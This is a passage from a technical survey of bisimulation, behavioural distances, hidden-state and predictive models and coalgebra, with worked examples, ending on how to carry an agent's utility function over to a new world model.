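They measured regret as the total data rate lost compared with the best policy. Regret rose roughly in proportion to the distance, and they describe the correlation as strong. Total variation showed a similar trend but separated good simulators from bad ones less clearly, because it compares only one step at a time. The metric could therefore help to choose a simulator before training, at least in this setting, where all the candidates came from data on one network with three devices.

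### Two corridors

In this example, one corridor has four cells and another has five, numbered from the left. The actions are left and right, and an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. Every step taken from the rightmost cell gives a reward of 1, all other steps give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. We match actions by name and transfer a policy from the four-cell corridor to the five-cell one.

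Both right ends have optimal value 10, because the agent can keep moving right and collect 1 at every step, but they are 2.52 apart. Suppose an agent starts at each right end and both move left four times and then right three times. The agent in the shorter corridor bumps into the left wall once, so after four moves both are in cell 1. After three moves right, both are in cell 4, which is the right end of the shorter corridor only. The agent in the shorter corridor now earns 1 and the other earns 0, a difference with weight 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478. If both then alternate between left and right, the difference recurs every second step. The total is 0.478 · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.478/0.19 ≈ 2.52, and no other sequence of moves gives more.

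| Cell in the five-cell corridor | Nearest cell in the four-cell corridor | Distance | Difference in optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.52 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.84 | 0.73 |

The distance between the right ends alone puts the regret bound above 50, and the distance between the left ends raises it to 20 · 3.84 ≈ 77. No policy can lose more than 10 here, because no optimal value exceeds 10. The transferred policy, "always move right", is optimal in the longer corridor, so the actual regret is zero.

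Hausdorff matching gives the same distances in the table, so it does not help. Matching a move left with a move right only makes it easier to find a step at which one agent earns a reward and the other doesn't.

The distance between two corridors is smaller when both are longer, since it takes more steps to expose the difference. But if one corridor is one cell longer than the other, the bound drops below 10 only when the shorter one has at least 24 cells.

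Rewards on a different scale cause a similar problem. If we compare the four-cell corridor with a copy whose right end gives a reward of 2, the right ends are at distance 10, although the two corridors have the same optimal policies.

A small distance, compared with 1 − γ, therefore guarantees that an optimal source policy transfers well, but the policy may also transfer well when the distance is large. A large distance may mean only that the models behave differently under some sequence of actions, even one that no sensible agent would choose. Castro (2019), in *Scalable Methods for Computing State Similarity in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls bisimulation metrics overly pessimistic because they consider worst-case differences, though he adds that some applications require this.

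Comparing the models under a single policy can reduce the pessimism, and Tao and colleagues extend the on-policy metric to two models. If both agents always move right, the distances for the matched cells shrink to the differences in value, which are 0 for four of the cells and 0.73 for the left end. But these distances bound only how differently that policy performs in the two corridors. Suppose each bump into the left wall of the longer corridor gives a reward of 5. An agent that always moves right never bumps into that wall, so the on-policy distances stay the same. Its policy still has a value of 10 at the right end, but walking left and repeatedly bumping into the wall would have a value of about 34.

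## Models with hidden states

The comparisons so far assume that the agent sees the current state. But the operator of the three-state machine may see that a bearing is worn without seeing which one. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) describes such cases by adding observations to an MDP. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives an observation ω and the state becomes t, with joint probability P(ω, t | s, a). The agent does not see s or t.

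In the usual definition, the observation depends only on a and t. Here we let it also depend on s, so that it can include the reward. If the agent did not observe the reward, two hidden states could produce the same observations forever and still give different rewards.

### Beliefs as states

A belief state b gives each hidden state s a probability b(s). After action a and observation ω, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

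b′(t) = Σ_s b(s) P(ω, t | s, a) / P(ω | b, a),

where P(ω | b, a), the total probability of observing ω, is the sum of b(s) P(ω, t | s, a) over all s and t.

In the version of the machine where right-bearing repairs work only half the time, consider an operator who sees only "good" or "worn". When a good machine becomes worn, the operator assigns probability 1/2 to each bearing being the worn one. If a repair fails, the probability that the right bearing is worn rises to 1.

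The states of the belief MDP are beliefs. Taking action a in belief b gives the average reward Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) and leads to the belief updated on observation ω with probability P(ω | b, a). The agent always knows its belief, so this is an ordinary MDP, though it often has infinitely many states. The earlier results about bisimulation and values therefore apply to beliefs.

If the machine starts good, only three beliefs can occur: certainly good, evenly split between left and right wear, and certainly right wear. With γ = 1/2, the even split has a value of about 9.7, the average of the values for left and right wear. The corresponding value is 10 in the abstract model that merged the two worn states with equal weights.

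### Hiding the coin

An equivalence relation on hidden states is a bisimulation if any two related states s and t satisfy P(ω, C | s, a) = P(ω, C | t, a) for every action a, observation ω and equivalence class C. Two hidden states are trace equivalent if, under every fixed sequence of actions, they give each sequence of observations the same probability. Bisimilar hidden states are trace equivalent, but the converse is false.

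For example, suppose the coin in the seen-coin game lands before the guess, but the agent can't see it. After the first step, the agent believes H and T each have probability 1/2, so either guess earns 1/2 on average and the start state is worth γ/2, the same as in the late-coin game. The two start states are trace equivalent. They are still not bisimilar as hidden states, but this no longer affects what the agent can earn.

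When traces record everything the agent sees, trace equivalence does preserve values. Suppose a policy π chooses each action from the actions and observations so far. The probability of the history a₁, ω₁, …, aₙ, ωₙ is then

π(a₁) π(a₂ | a₁, ω₁) … π(aₙ | a₁, ω₁, …, ωₙ₋₁) · P(ω₁, …, ωₙ | a₁, …, aₙ).

The factors with π depend only on the policy, and the last factor is the same for trace equivalent states. Every policy therefore produces the same histories with the same probabilities from both states, and so has the same expected reward. In the earlier MDP example with a reward of 2.5 for quitting, s had value 1.375 and s′ had value 1.25 because the agent could tell t₁ from t₂. If t₁ and t₂ are hidden, s also has value 1.25.

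Castro and colleagues compare trace equivalence with bisimulation for beliefs and find that they can coincide. Their strong belief bisimulation requires paired beliefs to have the same rewards and observation probabilities for each action, and to lead to paired beliefs after each observation. Trace equivalence is a strong belief bisimulation. Park's result about deterministic systems also applies here, because an action and an observation together determine the next belief.

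They also define a weak version, which compares the probabilities of observations separately from the probabilities of classes of next beliefs. For example, suppose a machine with one action emits heads or tails at each step. State A always emits heads and state B always emits tails. State C emits either with probability 1/2, then becomes A after heads and B after tails. State D does the same but becomes B after heads and A after tails. C and D have the same chance of emitting heads and the same chance of becoming A, so weak belief bisimulation pairs them, even though only C can start with two heads in a row. Castro and colleagues give a counterexample with the same structure.

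The weak version still preserves optimal values, because its conditions on rewards and next beliefs make it a bisimulation of the belief MDP. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0, C and D have the same expected total reward, although C gives either all of the possible reward or none. Predicting sequences of observations requires the strong version.

The relation between the two notions therefore depends on what the traces record and on what we compare.

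| Compared | A trace records | Trace equivalence is |
|---|---|---|
| MDP states | rewards and exact states | finer than bisimilarity |
| MDP states | each state's rewards for all actions | coarser than bisimilarity |
| hidden states | observations | coarser than bisimilarity |
| beliefs | observations | the same as strong belief bisimilarity |

### States made of predictions

A belief refers to hidden states. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed instead describing an agent's situation by predictions about what it could observe. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "reset, see 1". Its prediction p(t | h) is the probability of seeing t's observations if the agent takes t's actions after history h.

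Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, arrange all the predictions in an infinite system-dynamics matrix, with a row for each possible history and a column for each test. The matrix describes the system completely without using hidden states. They call its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, the linear dimension of the system.

If a POMDP with k hidden states models the system, the rank is at most k. If b is the belief after history h, then p(t | h) = Σ_s b(s) p(t | s), where p(t | s) is the probability that t succeeds from hidden state s. Every row is therefore a weighted average of the same k rows, one for each hidden state.

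For the machine with states A, B and C, started in C, part of the matrix looks like this.

| History | heads | tails | heads, heads | heads, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| heads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bisimulation merges none of the three states, since they emit heads with probabilities 1, 0 and 1/2. But the row for no history, which comes from C, is the average of the rows for A and B in every column, because from C the machine emits either all heads or all tails, with probability 1/2 each. C therefore gives the same predictions as an even mixture of A and B, and the matrix has rank two.

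If the rank is k, we can choose k linearly independent columns. The corresponding tests are called core tests, and every other prediction is a fixed linear combination of theirs. A linear predictive state representation uses the k predictions as its state. After action a and observation ω, the new prediction for a core test q is

p(q | h, a, ω) = p(aωq | h) / p(aω | h),

where aωq is the test that begins with a and ω and continues with q. The numerator and denominator are both linear combinations of the old core predictions.

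An example from Littman and colleagues has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system left or right with probability 1/2 each, or leaves it in place if the move would take it off the row. The action "reset" moves it to the rightmost position. The agent observes 1 if it resets from the rightmost position and 0 otherwise. After 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 floats from the rightmost position, a reset gives 1 with probability 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.3125, and this probability falls towards 0.2 with more floats. No fixed number of recent observations is enough to predict it, because the agent must know how long ago it last reset.

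The core tests here can be "reset, see 1" after 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 further floats. With predictions x₀ to x₄, each float shifts the list by one place and adds the new last entry

x₄ + ¾x₃ − ¾x₂ − x₁/16 + x₀/16.

From the starting values this gives 0.3125, as it should. Some of the coefficients are negative, which a POMDP's transition probabilities can't be.

With a nonlinear update, predictions can also be much more compact than hidden states. In the float example, x₀ and x₁ are enough, because together they determine how far along the sequence the system is. Singh and colleagues describe a k-bit register that the agent can rotate in either direction. The agent sees only the leftmost bit and can flip it. A POMDP needs 2ᵏ states for this and a linear representation needs 2ᵏ core tests, but k + 1 predictions are enough with a nonlinear update. For ten bits, that is 11 instead of 1,024. Littman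 and colleagues hoped that predictions would be easier to learn than hidden states, since they can be checked directly against data, but left this for later work.

### Testing equivalence in polynomial time

The rank argument also gives a fast way to check trace equivalence. Each test has an outcome vector listing the probability that it succeeds from each hidden state. The procedure starts with the empty test, whose vector is all ones. It then extends each kept test by putting one action and observation in front, and keeps the longer test only if its vector is not a linear combination of those already kept. With n hidden states it keeps at most n vectors, so it soon stops. The vector of every possible test is then a linear combination of the kept ones, so two beliefs are trace equivalent exactly when each kept vector has the same average under both.

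With the states in the order A, B, C, the vectors for the coin machine are:

| Test | Vector | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (1, 1, 1) | yes |
| heads | (1, 0, 1/2) | yes |
| tails | (0, 1, 1/2) | no, it is "empty" minus "heads" |
| heads, heads | (1, 0, 1/2) | no, it repeats "heads" |
| tails, heads | (0, 0, 0) | no |

Certainty that the state is C and an even mixture of A and B both give 1 and 1/2 on the two kept vectors, which proves that they agree on sequences of any length. Littman and colleagues use essentially the same search to find core tests.

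The procedure comes from the theory of probabilistic automata, machines that read a word, move at random after each letter, and accept the word with some probability. Two such automata are equivalent if they accept every word with the same probability. Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues (2011), in *Language Equivalence for Probabilistic Automata*, credit Tzeng with the polynomial-time algorithm, though they note that it also follows from older work by Schützenberger on minimising weighted automata. To compare two POMDPs, we place them side by side and treat each action-observation pair as a letter. Kiefer and colleagues reduce the running time to the order of |Σ|n³, where |Σ| is the number of letters and n is the total number of states in the two automata. If the automata are not equivalent, they accept some word of length at most n with different probabilities.

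Trace equivalence is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic models without probabilities, where linear dependence can't be used to prune the search. But probabilities don't make every comparison easier, since no algorithm can decide whether one probabilistic automaton accepts every word with at least as high a probability as another.

Kiefer and colleagues also give a faster randomised algorithm. It assigns random numbers to the letters, and the user can make its error probability as small as desired. One of their tests uses Herman's protocol, in which processes in a ring pass tokens at random until only one token is left. One version of the program announces each round at the beginning of its main loop, and the other announces it at the end. The resulting automata are not bisimilar, but an outside observer cannot tell them apart. For 15 processes, the automata have 612 and 613 states. The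 deterministic algorithm took 93 seconds to confirm that they are equivalent, and the randomised one took 4 seconds.

Doyen, Henzinger and Raskin, in *Equivalence of Labeled Markov Chains*, reduce the equivalence problem for Markov chains with labelled states to the equivalence problem for probabilistic automata. They also give an alternative algorithm based on a new definition of bisimulation for probabilistic automata.

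### Many models of one interface

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) want to test AI agents in simulated environments that take little compute to run, so they look for small models that no agent could distinguish from the original. They use the term "interface" for the probabilities of all observation sequences given all action sequences. Their models, called transducers, have the general form P(ω, t | s, a).

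Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move the top card of a deck to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and sees only the colour of the top card. A full deck has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders. Bisimulation merges orders with the same colour pattern, which leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ states. They suggest remembering only how many red and black cards have appeared since the last shuffle, but these counts predict the next colour only until the deck has gone round once. After that, the robot must also remember the order of the colours.

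They prove that merging states by a map preserves the interface and the Markov property exactly when the merged states form a bisimulation. Merged states must match jointly in the observation and the next class, as in the definition above. Their printed definition of bisimulation compares the two separately, which would merge C with D, but their proof uses the joint condition.

Bisimulation may not lead to a unique smallest model. The machine that starts in C has three states, none of which merge. A machine with only the states A and B, which starts in each with probability 1/2, has the same interface. Both machines are minimal under bisimulation, but they aren't isomorphic. Allowing a tolerance doesn't help, because C is redundant only as a mixture of A and B and isn't close to either.

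Merging by linear combinations removes this kind of redundancy, but sometimes only with negative "probabilities". Suppose a box announces two bits. The agent then says "left" or "right", and the box repeats the chosen bit and announces two new random bits. Each of the four pairs is a state, and no two are bisimilar. But the prediction for each test depends linearly on the two bits, so the rank is three, and the pair (1, 1) behaves like the combination

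(1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0).

The weights add up to 1, but one of them is −1. If the weights must be probabilities, three hidden states aren't enough. In each hidden state, the probabilities of "left gives 1" and "right gives 1" form a point in a square, and the four pairs are its corners. A corner is never an average of other points in the square, so each pair needs its own hidden state.

Singh and colleagues report that Herbert Jaeger constructed a system of rank three that no finite POMDP can model. For another such system, take a device that emits a or b. After n a's in a row, it emits another with probability

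(2 + cos(n + 1)) / (3(2 + cos n)),

with angles in radians, and every b sets n back to 0. Three numbers proportional to 1, cos n and sin n are enough to predict everything. In a model with finitely many hidden states, the probability of another a would settle into a repeating pattern during a long run of a's. Here it never does, because no whole number of steps makes a whole number of turns.

Rosas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Linear reduction always reaches the smallest dimension, and there are practical algorithms for it. But the reduced model can't be run as a simulation that moves at random from state to state, because its transition "probabilities" can be negative. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest model with ordinary probabilities.

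### Merging equivalent beliefs

Merging bisimilar beliefs instead of hidden states gives a result that doesn't depend on the model we start from. Suppose two agents use different models of the same interface, each starting with the right initial probabilities. After a history h, both agents' beliefs give every test t the same probability p(t | h), because the interface determines it. Two beliefs are bisimilar exactly when they give every test the same probability, so in both models each class of bisimilar beliefs corresponds to one distinct row of the system-dynamics matrix.

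The resulting model is the ε-transducer, which Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield studied in 2015. Rosas and colleagues prove that it is the smallest predictive model of the interface, and that merging bisimilar states in any predictive model produces it. A model is predictive if its state contains no information about future observations that isn't already in the history. The two-state machine with A and B isn't predictive, because its hidden state determines the first observation before anyone sees it.

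The ε-transducer can be larger than a model with hidden states, since it has to represent every distinct state of knowledge.

| System | Hidden states needed | Rank | States of the ε-transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads forever or tails forever | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| box with two announced bits, starting from (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| float and reset | 5 | 5 | infinitely many |
| device with the cosine rule | no finite number | 3 | infinitely many |

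In the first row, the three states are "not yet known", "heads forever" and "tails forever". Suppose one agent uses the model that starts in C, and another uses the model with only A and B. After merging equivalent beliefs, both models have these three states. The agents can translate between their beliefs by matching histories, and they agree on the probability of every observation and on the expected observed reward of every policy.

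Models that make the same predictions need not agree about anything else. When the first agent is certain of C, the second is evenly split between A and B, so a single hidden state in one model corresponds to a mixture of hidden states in the other. The models also disagree about whether the machine's outcome is settled before the first observation, and no experiment can decide between them. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proves that this ambiguity is general, since for any finite number of turns, every POMDP is indistinguishable from one that is deterministic apart from its uncertain initial state. This holds because one can draw the result of every possible random event before the first turn and store the results in the initial state.

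The ε-transducer also drops any part of the world that never affects an observation. Suppose two hidden states differ only in whether a lamp in a sealed room is on, and nothing the agent can do or see depends on the lamp. The ε-transducer puts both states in the same class, so an agent that cares whether the lamp is on can't represent that preference in the merged model.

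## The coalgebraic account of behaviour

Transition systems, MDPs and POMDPs each have their own definition of bisimulation, but the proofs about them are nearly the same. Coalgebra, a branch of category theory, lets one proof cover many kinds of system. *Basics of (co)algebras* (Petrişan, 2025) traces coalgebra to Michael Arbib and Ernest Manes's work on automata. Peter Aczel and Nax Mendler then extended Park and Milner's bisimulation to all coalgebras. *Universal coalgebra* (Rutten, 2000) developed these ideas into a general theory of systems.

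### Systems as functions

A coalgebra is a set S of states together with a function α from S to F(S), where F is a rule that builds a set F(S) from any set S. The element α(s) contains everything we can see in state s and everything that may come next. The choice of F determines the kind of system.

| Kind of system | F(S) | What α(s) contains |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic automaton with inputs A and outputs B | B × S^A | an output, and a next state for each input |
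| labelled transition system | P(A × S) | the set of pairs (a, t) such that s has an a-arrow to t |
| Markov chain | D(S) | a distribution over next states |
| MDP | (ℝ × D(S))^A | a reward and a next-state distribution for each action |

Here X^A is the set of functions from A to X, P(X) is the set of subsets of X, and D(X) is the set of probability distributions on X that give positive probability to only finitely many elements. In *Relating coalgebraic notions of bisimulation*, Staton (2011) lets the probabilities add up to less than 1, so a process can stop with the remaining probability.

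F must also turn each function f from S to T into a function F(f) from F(S) to F(T), preserving identity functions and composition. A rule that maps sets and functions this way is called a functor. For subsets, F(f) applies f to every member. For distributions, it gives each t in T the total probability of all states s with f(s) = t.

A homomorphism between two coalgebras of the same functor is a function f that satisfies

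F(f)(α_S(s)) = α_T(f(s)) for every s.

In words, taking a step and then translating gives the same result as translating and then stepping. For transition systems, this means that f preserves every arrow and that every arrow from f(s) is the image of an arrow from s. For MDPs, it gives the equations of an MDP homomorphism that keeps action names unchanged. The map from the colleague's three-state machine to the engineer's two-state one satisfies these equations.

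### The final coalgebra

A coalgebra is final for F if every coalgebra of F has exactly one homomorphism into it. For deterministic automata, the final coalgebra is the set of all behaviours, where a behaviour is a function φ that gives an output for every finite sequence of inputs. These functions are the states of an automaton. The output of φ is its value on the empty sequence, and input b takes φ to the function that sends each sequence v to φ(bv).

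Suppose a lamp has a button and its inputs are "press" and "wait". One model has two states, off and on, and pressing switches between them. Another counts presses from 0 to 3 and then starts again, and the lamp is lit when the count is odd. The homomorphisms from these models into the final coalgebra map their six states to only two behaviours. Off, 0 and 2 go to the function that outputs "lit" exactly when the input sequence contains an odd number of presses, and on, 1 and 3 go to the function that does so for an even number.

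This homomorphism is unique. Any homomorphism h must preserve outputs, so h(s) maps the empty sequence to the output of s. It must also respect steps, so h(s)(bv) = h(s′)(v), where s′ is the state that s reaches on input b. These two conditions determine h(s) for every state s, first on sequences of length 0, then 1, and so on.

Two states of an automaton are bisimilar exactly when they map to the same point of the final coalgebra. Rutten gives a proof, from earlier work with Daniele Turi, for every functor that has a final coalgebra and meets a condition explained below.

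Bisimilar points of a final coalgebra are equal, so coinduction can prove an equation by finding a bisimulation that relates its two sides. For example, infinite sequences of letters from a set A form the final coalgebra for F(S) = A × S, where each step outputs a letter. Let zip merge two sequences by taking letters from each in turn. To show that zip(aaa…, bbb…) = abab…, Rutten pairs the two sides of the equation, and also pairs zip(bbb…, aaa…) with baba…. Both sequences in the first pair output a and move to the second pair, while both sequences in the second output b and return to the first. The two pairs therefore form a bisimulation, so the sequences in each pair are equal.

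### Building the final coalgebra

One way to construct the final coalgebra is to increase the depth of observation step by step. Let 1 be a set with a single element, so that all next states look alike. For transition systems, F(1) records only which actions a state enables, and F(F(1)) also records which actions each arrow makes possible next. At the first stage, the starts of the two drinks machines, A0 and B0, both give {coin}. At the second, A0 gives {(coin, {tea, coffee})} and B0 gives {(coin, {tea}), (coin, {coffee})}. Partition refinement also separated them in its second round. For MDPs, F(1) records a reward for each action, which is the information Dean and Givan's algorithm starts from.

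For deterministic automata, the final coalgebra consists of all consistent infinite sequences of such stages. Transition systems with finite branching need another method, because the limit of the stages contains points that are not the behaviour of any state in such a system. Rutten's method places one copy of every sufficiently small system side by side and merges bisimilar states. This proves that a final coalgebra exists but gives no convenient description of it.

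If branching is unlimited, no final coalgebra exists. The function α of a final coalgebra Z is always a one-to-one correspondence between Z and F(Z), and no set corresponds one to one with the set of its own subsets.

A final coalgebra can also be uninformative. For F(S) = D(S), it has a single point, because an observer cannot tell apart the states of a Markov chain without labels or rewards. Giving each state a label from a set L changes the functor to L × D(S), under which states can behave differently.

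### Spans and cocongruences

Two systems can behave alike without a homomorphism between them in either direction. Suppose one system cycles through two states and another through three, with the same action at every step. A homomorphism from the first to the second would need a state on the three-cycle that returns to itself after two steps, and there is none. The other direction fails in the same way. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) also uses a two-state and a three-state system to explain why bisimulation is needed.

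Aczel and Mendler call a relation R between S and T a bisimulation if R can be given a transition function that makes the projections (s, t) ↦ s and (s, t) ↦ t homomorphisms. R is then a third system that maps to both S and T. Two homomorphisms out of a common system are called a span. In the example, R contains all six pairs, which form a cycle of six. Going around this cycle once takes the first component around the two-cycle three times and the second component around the three-cycle twice.

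The alternative is a cospan, or cocongruence, which consists of homomorphisms f from S and g from T into a common system Z. It identifies s with t when f(s) = g(t). Here both cycles map to a one-state loop.

The span definition gives the usual bisimulation for MDPs. A transition function on R assigns to each pair (s, t) in R and each action a a reward r and a distribution λ over pairs in R. The first projection is a homomorphism exactly when r is the reward for taking a in s and the first marginal of λ is P(· | s, a). The second projection is a homomorphism exactly when r is the reward for taking a in t and the second marginal of λ is P(· | t, a). So R is a bisimulation exactly when, for every action, paired states have equal rewards and their next-state distributions have a coupling that uses only pairs in R. This is the coupling form of the earlier definition. In *Bisimulation for probabilistic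 transition systems*, de Vink and Rutten (1998) proved the corresponding result for Larsen and Skou's systems, which have no rewards, and extended the definition to continuous distributions. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues proved a similar result for measurable state spaces without requiring the relation to be an equivalence.

### When the definitions agree

Every span gives a cospan. Given a bisimulation R, we can place S and T side by side and merge any states linked by a chain of R-pairs. Because R has its own transition function, merged states have the same next step once their next states are merged too, so the quotient is a coalgebra.

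The converse holds if F preserves weak pullbacks. Suppose f and g map S and T into Z, and let R be the set of pairs (s, t) with f(s) = g(t). Preserving weak pullbacks means that whenever p in F(S) and q in F(T) have the same image in F(Z), some element of F(R) has projections p and q. Applying this to p = α_S(s) and q = α_T(t) for each pair in R gives R a transition function, so R is a bisimulation.

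For subsets, the required element is the set of all pairs from p and q that match in Z. For distributions, it is the coupling p(u)q(v)/p(C) used earlier to show that equal class probabilities are sufficient. All functors in the first table meet the condition, so the two definitions give the same bisimilar states for them. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025), which applies coalgebra to a theory of how brains predict their sensory input, also uses only functors that meet the condition.

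The definitions can disagree for other functors. Let F(S) be the set of triples of states with at most two distinct entries. Take two states, s and t, with α(s) = (s, s, t) and α(t) = (s, t, t). The states carry no observations, and both map to a single state z with α(z) = (z, z, z), so the cospan definition identifies them. A span relating s and t would need a triple of pairs with first components s, s, t and second components s, t, t. That triple is ((s, s), (s, t), (t, t)), which has three distinct entries, so F does not allow it and the span definition does not identify s and t.

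Staton reports that many researchers regard equality in the final coalgebra as the right notion of bisimilarity, a view that favours cospans. Spans are closer to the relations people write down in proofs, but *Aczel-Mendler Bisimulations in a Regular Category* (2023) points out that some of their properties depend on a form of the axiom of choice. For example, a pair of states may have a different coupling in each of two bisimulations, and the union of the bisimulations needs one coupling for every pair. With continuous states, it may not be possible to make these choices measurably, a problem Ferns and Precup also had to overcome for bisimulation metrics. Staton compares spans and cospans with two other definitions, and all four coincide for transition systems.

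### Distances from functors

The same approach produces behavioural distances, if we can turn a distance d on S into a distance on F(S). *Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics* (2017), by Paolo Baldan and colleagues, does this with an evaluation function ev, which reduces an element of F([0, 1]) to a single number. (They allow other upper limits than 1.) The lifted distance between p and q in F(S) is the largest value, or supremum, of

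|ev(F(f)(p)) − ev(F(f)(q))|

over all functions f from S to [0, 1] with |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ d(u, v). For distributions, taking ev to be the average gives the dual form of the Kantorovich distance. For sets, taking the maximum gives the Hausdorff distance.

*Behavioral Metrics via Functor Lifting* (2014) then computes the distance between states by iteration. Every pair starts at distance zero, and each round replaces the distance between s and t with the lifted distance between α(s) and α(t). The paper proves a continuity property for finite sets and for distributions with finitely many outcomes, so the iteration need not continue past the limit of the finite rounds. With a suitable lifting, this iteration computes the bisimulation metric for MDPs.

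The same method gives a distance between the drinks machines. Arrows with different actions are at distance 1, and arrows with the same action are at half the distance between their targets. A1 offers coffee and B1 does not, so the Hausdorff distance between their sets of arrows is 1. A1 and B2 are also at distance 1, because only A1 offers tea. Every match for the coin arrow from A0 is therefore at distance 1/2 from it, so the two machines are at distance 1/2.

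The choice of evaluation function, ev, can also change the distances greatly. If ev takes the largest value that has positive probability instead of the average, a repair that fails once in a thousand times is as far from a reliable repair as one that always fails.

### Open maps

André Joyal, Mogens Nielsen and Glynn Winskel described bisimulation through paths instead of functors, and *Controller synthesis for bisimulation equivalence* (2007) sets out their definition. A map f from system X to system Y is open if, whenever f sends a path p in X to a path in Y that can be extended to a longer path q, p has an extension that f sends to q. Two systems are bisimilar if some third system has open maps to both.

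We can map the drinks machine B to A by sending B0 to A0, both B1 and B2 to A1, and B3 to A2. This map preserves every arrow, but it isn't open, because it sends the path from B0 to B1 to the path from A0 to A1, which can be extended with a coffee arrow, while B1 has no coffee arrow. The map from the unrolling to the loop is open because every step around the loop has a counterpart in the unrolling.

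According to *Path category for free* (2018), open maps are particularly suitable when behaviour depends on history. For a class of functors with nondeterministic branching, the paper also constructs paths for which the open maps are exactly the coalgebra homomorphisms. Sławomir Lasota had earlier translated open maps into coalgebras.

### Choosing the functor

The main benefit of this generality is that one proof covers many kinds of system. Rutten proves for arbitrary functors that unions of bisimulations are bisimulations and that every bisimulation equivalence has a quotient. Under the weak pullback condition, he also proves that composing two bisimulations gives another. Defining bisimulation for a new kind of system only requires writing down its functor, often by combining familiar ones.

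Rutten doesn't expect the theory to yield difficult theorems about particular kinds of system, just as universal algebra doesn't yield deep theorems about groups. The theory also doesn't determine which functor to use, and in the earlier examples small changes to the functor affect which states count as equivalent.

| Functor | Replacement | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| MDPs: (ℝ × D(S))^A | P(ℝ × D(S)) | the states H and T merge, because action names no longer count |
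| hidden states: (D(Ω × S))^A | (D(Ω) × D(S))^A | the coin states C and D merge, though only C can start with two heads |
| transition systems: P(A × S) | finite multisets of A × S | workshops with different numbers of lamps separate |

Here Ω is the set of observations, and a multiset can contain the same element several times. The first replacement gives lax bisimulation and, with the Hausdorff distance, the lax metric.

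Trace equivalence comes from changing both the states and the functor. We take sets of original states as the new states and obtain a deterministic automaton, in which each action leads from a set to the set of all states its members can reach by that action. The output at each set shows whether it is non-empty. The behaviour of a set is then exactly its set of traces, so the initial states of the two drinks machines map to the same point of the new functor's final coalgebra.

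Choosing the sets F(S) is not enough to determine which states are equivalent, because the functor's action on functions also matters. Rutten's example is a system in which each state has a family of sets of states. Given a function f, one functor applies f to each set in the family. Another puts a set W in the new family exactly when the old family contains the set of all states that f sends into W. Suppose state s has the family that contains only {s}, and state u has the empty family. Under the first functor, s and u are not equivalent, because one family has a member and the other has none. Under the second they are equivalent, because once f merges s and u, the set of states that f sends into W is never {s} alone, so both families become empty.

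## Rewards, and using these maps to carry values between models

An agent's goal may refer to the states of a model that the agent later replaces. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose task is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, but the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. He uses "ontology" for the set of states and dynamics by which an agent models its world. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each state of the old ontology but none to the states of the new one.

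The natural remedy is to find a map f from the new states to the old ones and give each new state t the utility U(f(t)). Bisimulations and MDP homomorphisms preserve values, so they seem well suited to supplying f. Treating U(s) as the reward for any action taken in s turns the old ontology into an MDP, but the new ontology still has no rewards.

### A circular test

The difficulty follows from three premises:

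1. Translating a utility function from one model to another requires a relation between their states.
2. MDP bisimulations and homomorphisms test such a relation by comparing transitions and rewards in both models.
3. The new model has no rewards until someone has translated the utility function.

The test therefore requires the result of the translation it was supposed to justify. We could try to run it without that result, either by leaving rewards out or by copying the old rewards into the new model.

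Bisimulation becomes trivial when neither model has rewards or observations and every action is available in every state. The relation that pairs every state with every other, across both models, then has a single equivalence class C, and P(C | s, a) = 1 for every state s and action a. The relation is therefore a bisimulation, so all states are bisimilar. Even a detailed model of a chess game, a factory or the weather would be bisimilar to a model with one state.

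This is why learned encoders can collapse to a single vector when rewards are sparse. The encoder also collapsed when *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) removed reward prediction from an agent, and the agent performed worse. Training can avoid collapse even though the loss permits it. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, in an idealised version of training, the columns of the representation keep their lengths and the angles between them, so they can't all become the same. The proof requires the predictor to adapt faster than the encoder. But the distinctions that survive then depend on the training process, and they may not be the ones a designer cares about.

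The forum post *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* raises the problem for mental models in general, since a model that tracks nothing predicts its own next state perfectly. The post proposes that a useful model must also contain enough information to compute the agent's utility. This works for simplifying a world whose states already have utilities, but not for translating values to a new model, because the utilities of the new model's states are what we are trying to find.

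The post contrasts this with a stricter condition from John Wentworth, under which the model must predict the world, not only its own next state. This rules out the empty model without referring to utility. But a model that predicts every detail of the world's next state may have to keep nearly all the information, so the stricter condition is mainly useful for predictions over long distances, where noise has erased most of the detail.

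### Copied rewards always fit

Now suppose we copy the old rewards. Let M be the old model and N the new one, and let f and the action maps g_t respect transitions:

P_M(s | f(t), g_t(a)) = Σ P_N(u | t, a), where the sum runs over all u with f(u) = s.

We can define the new rewards by R_N(t, a) = R_M(f(t), g_t(a)), so that f and g_t satisfy the reward equation for an MDP homomorphism by definition. If they are onto, they now form a homomorphism, and V∗_N(t) = V∗_M(f(t)) for every new state t.

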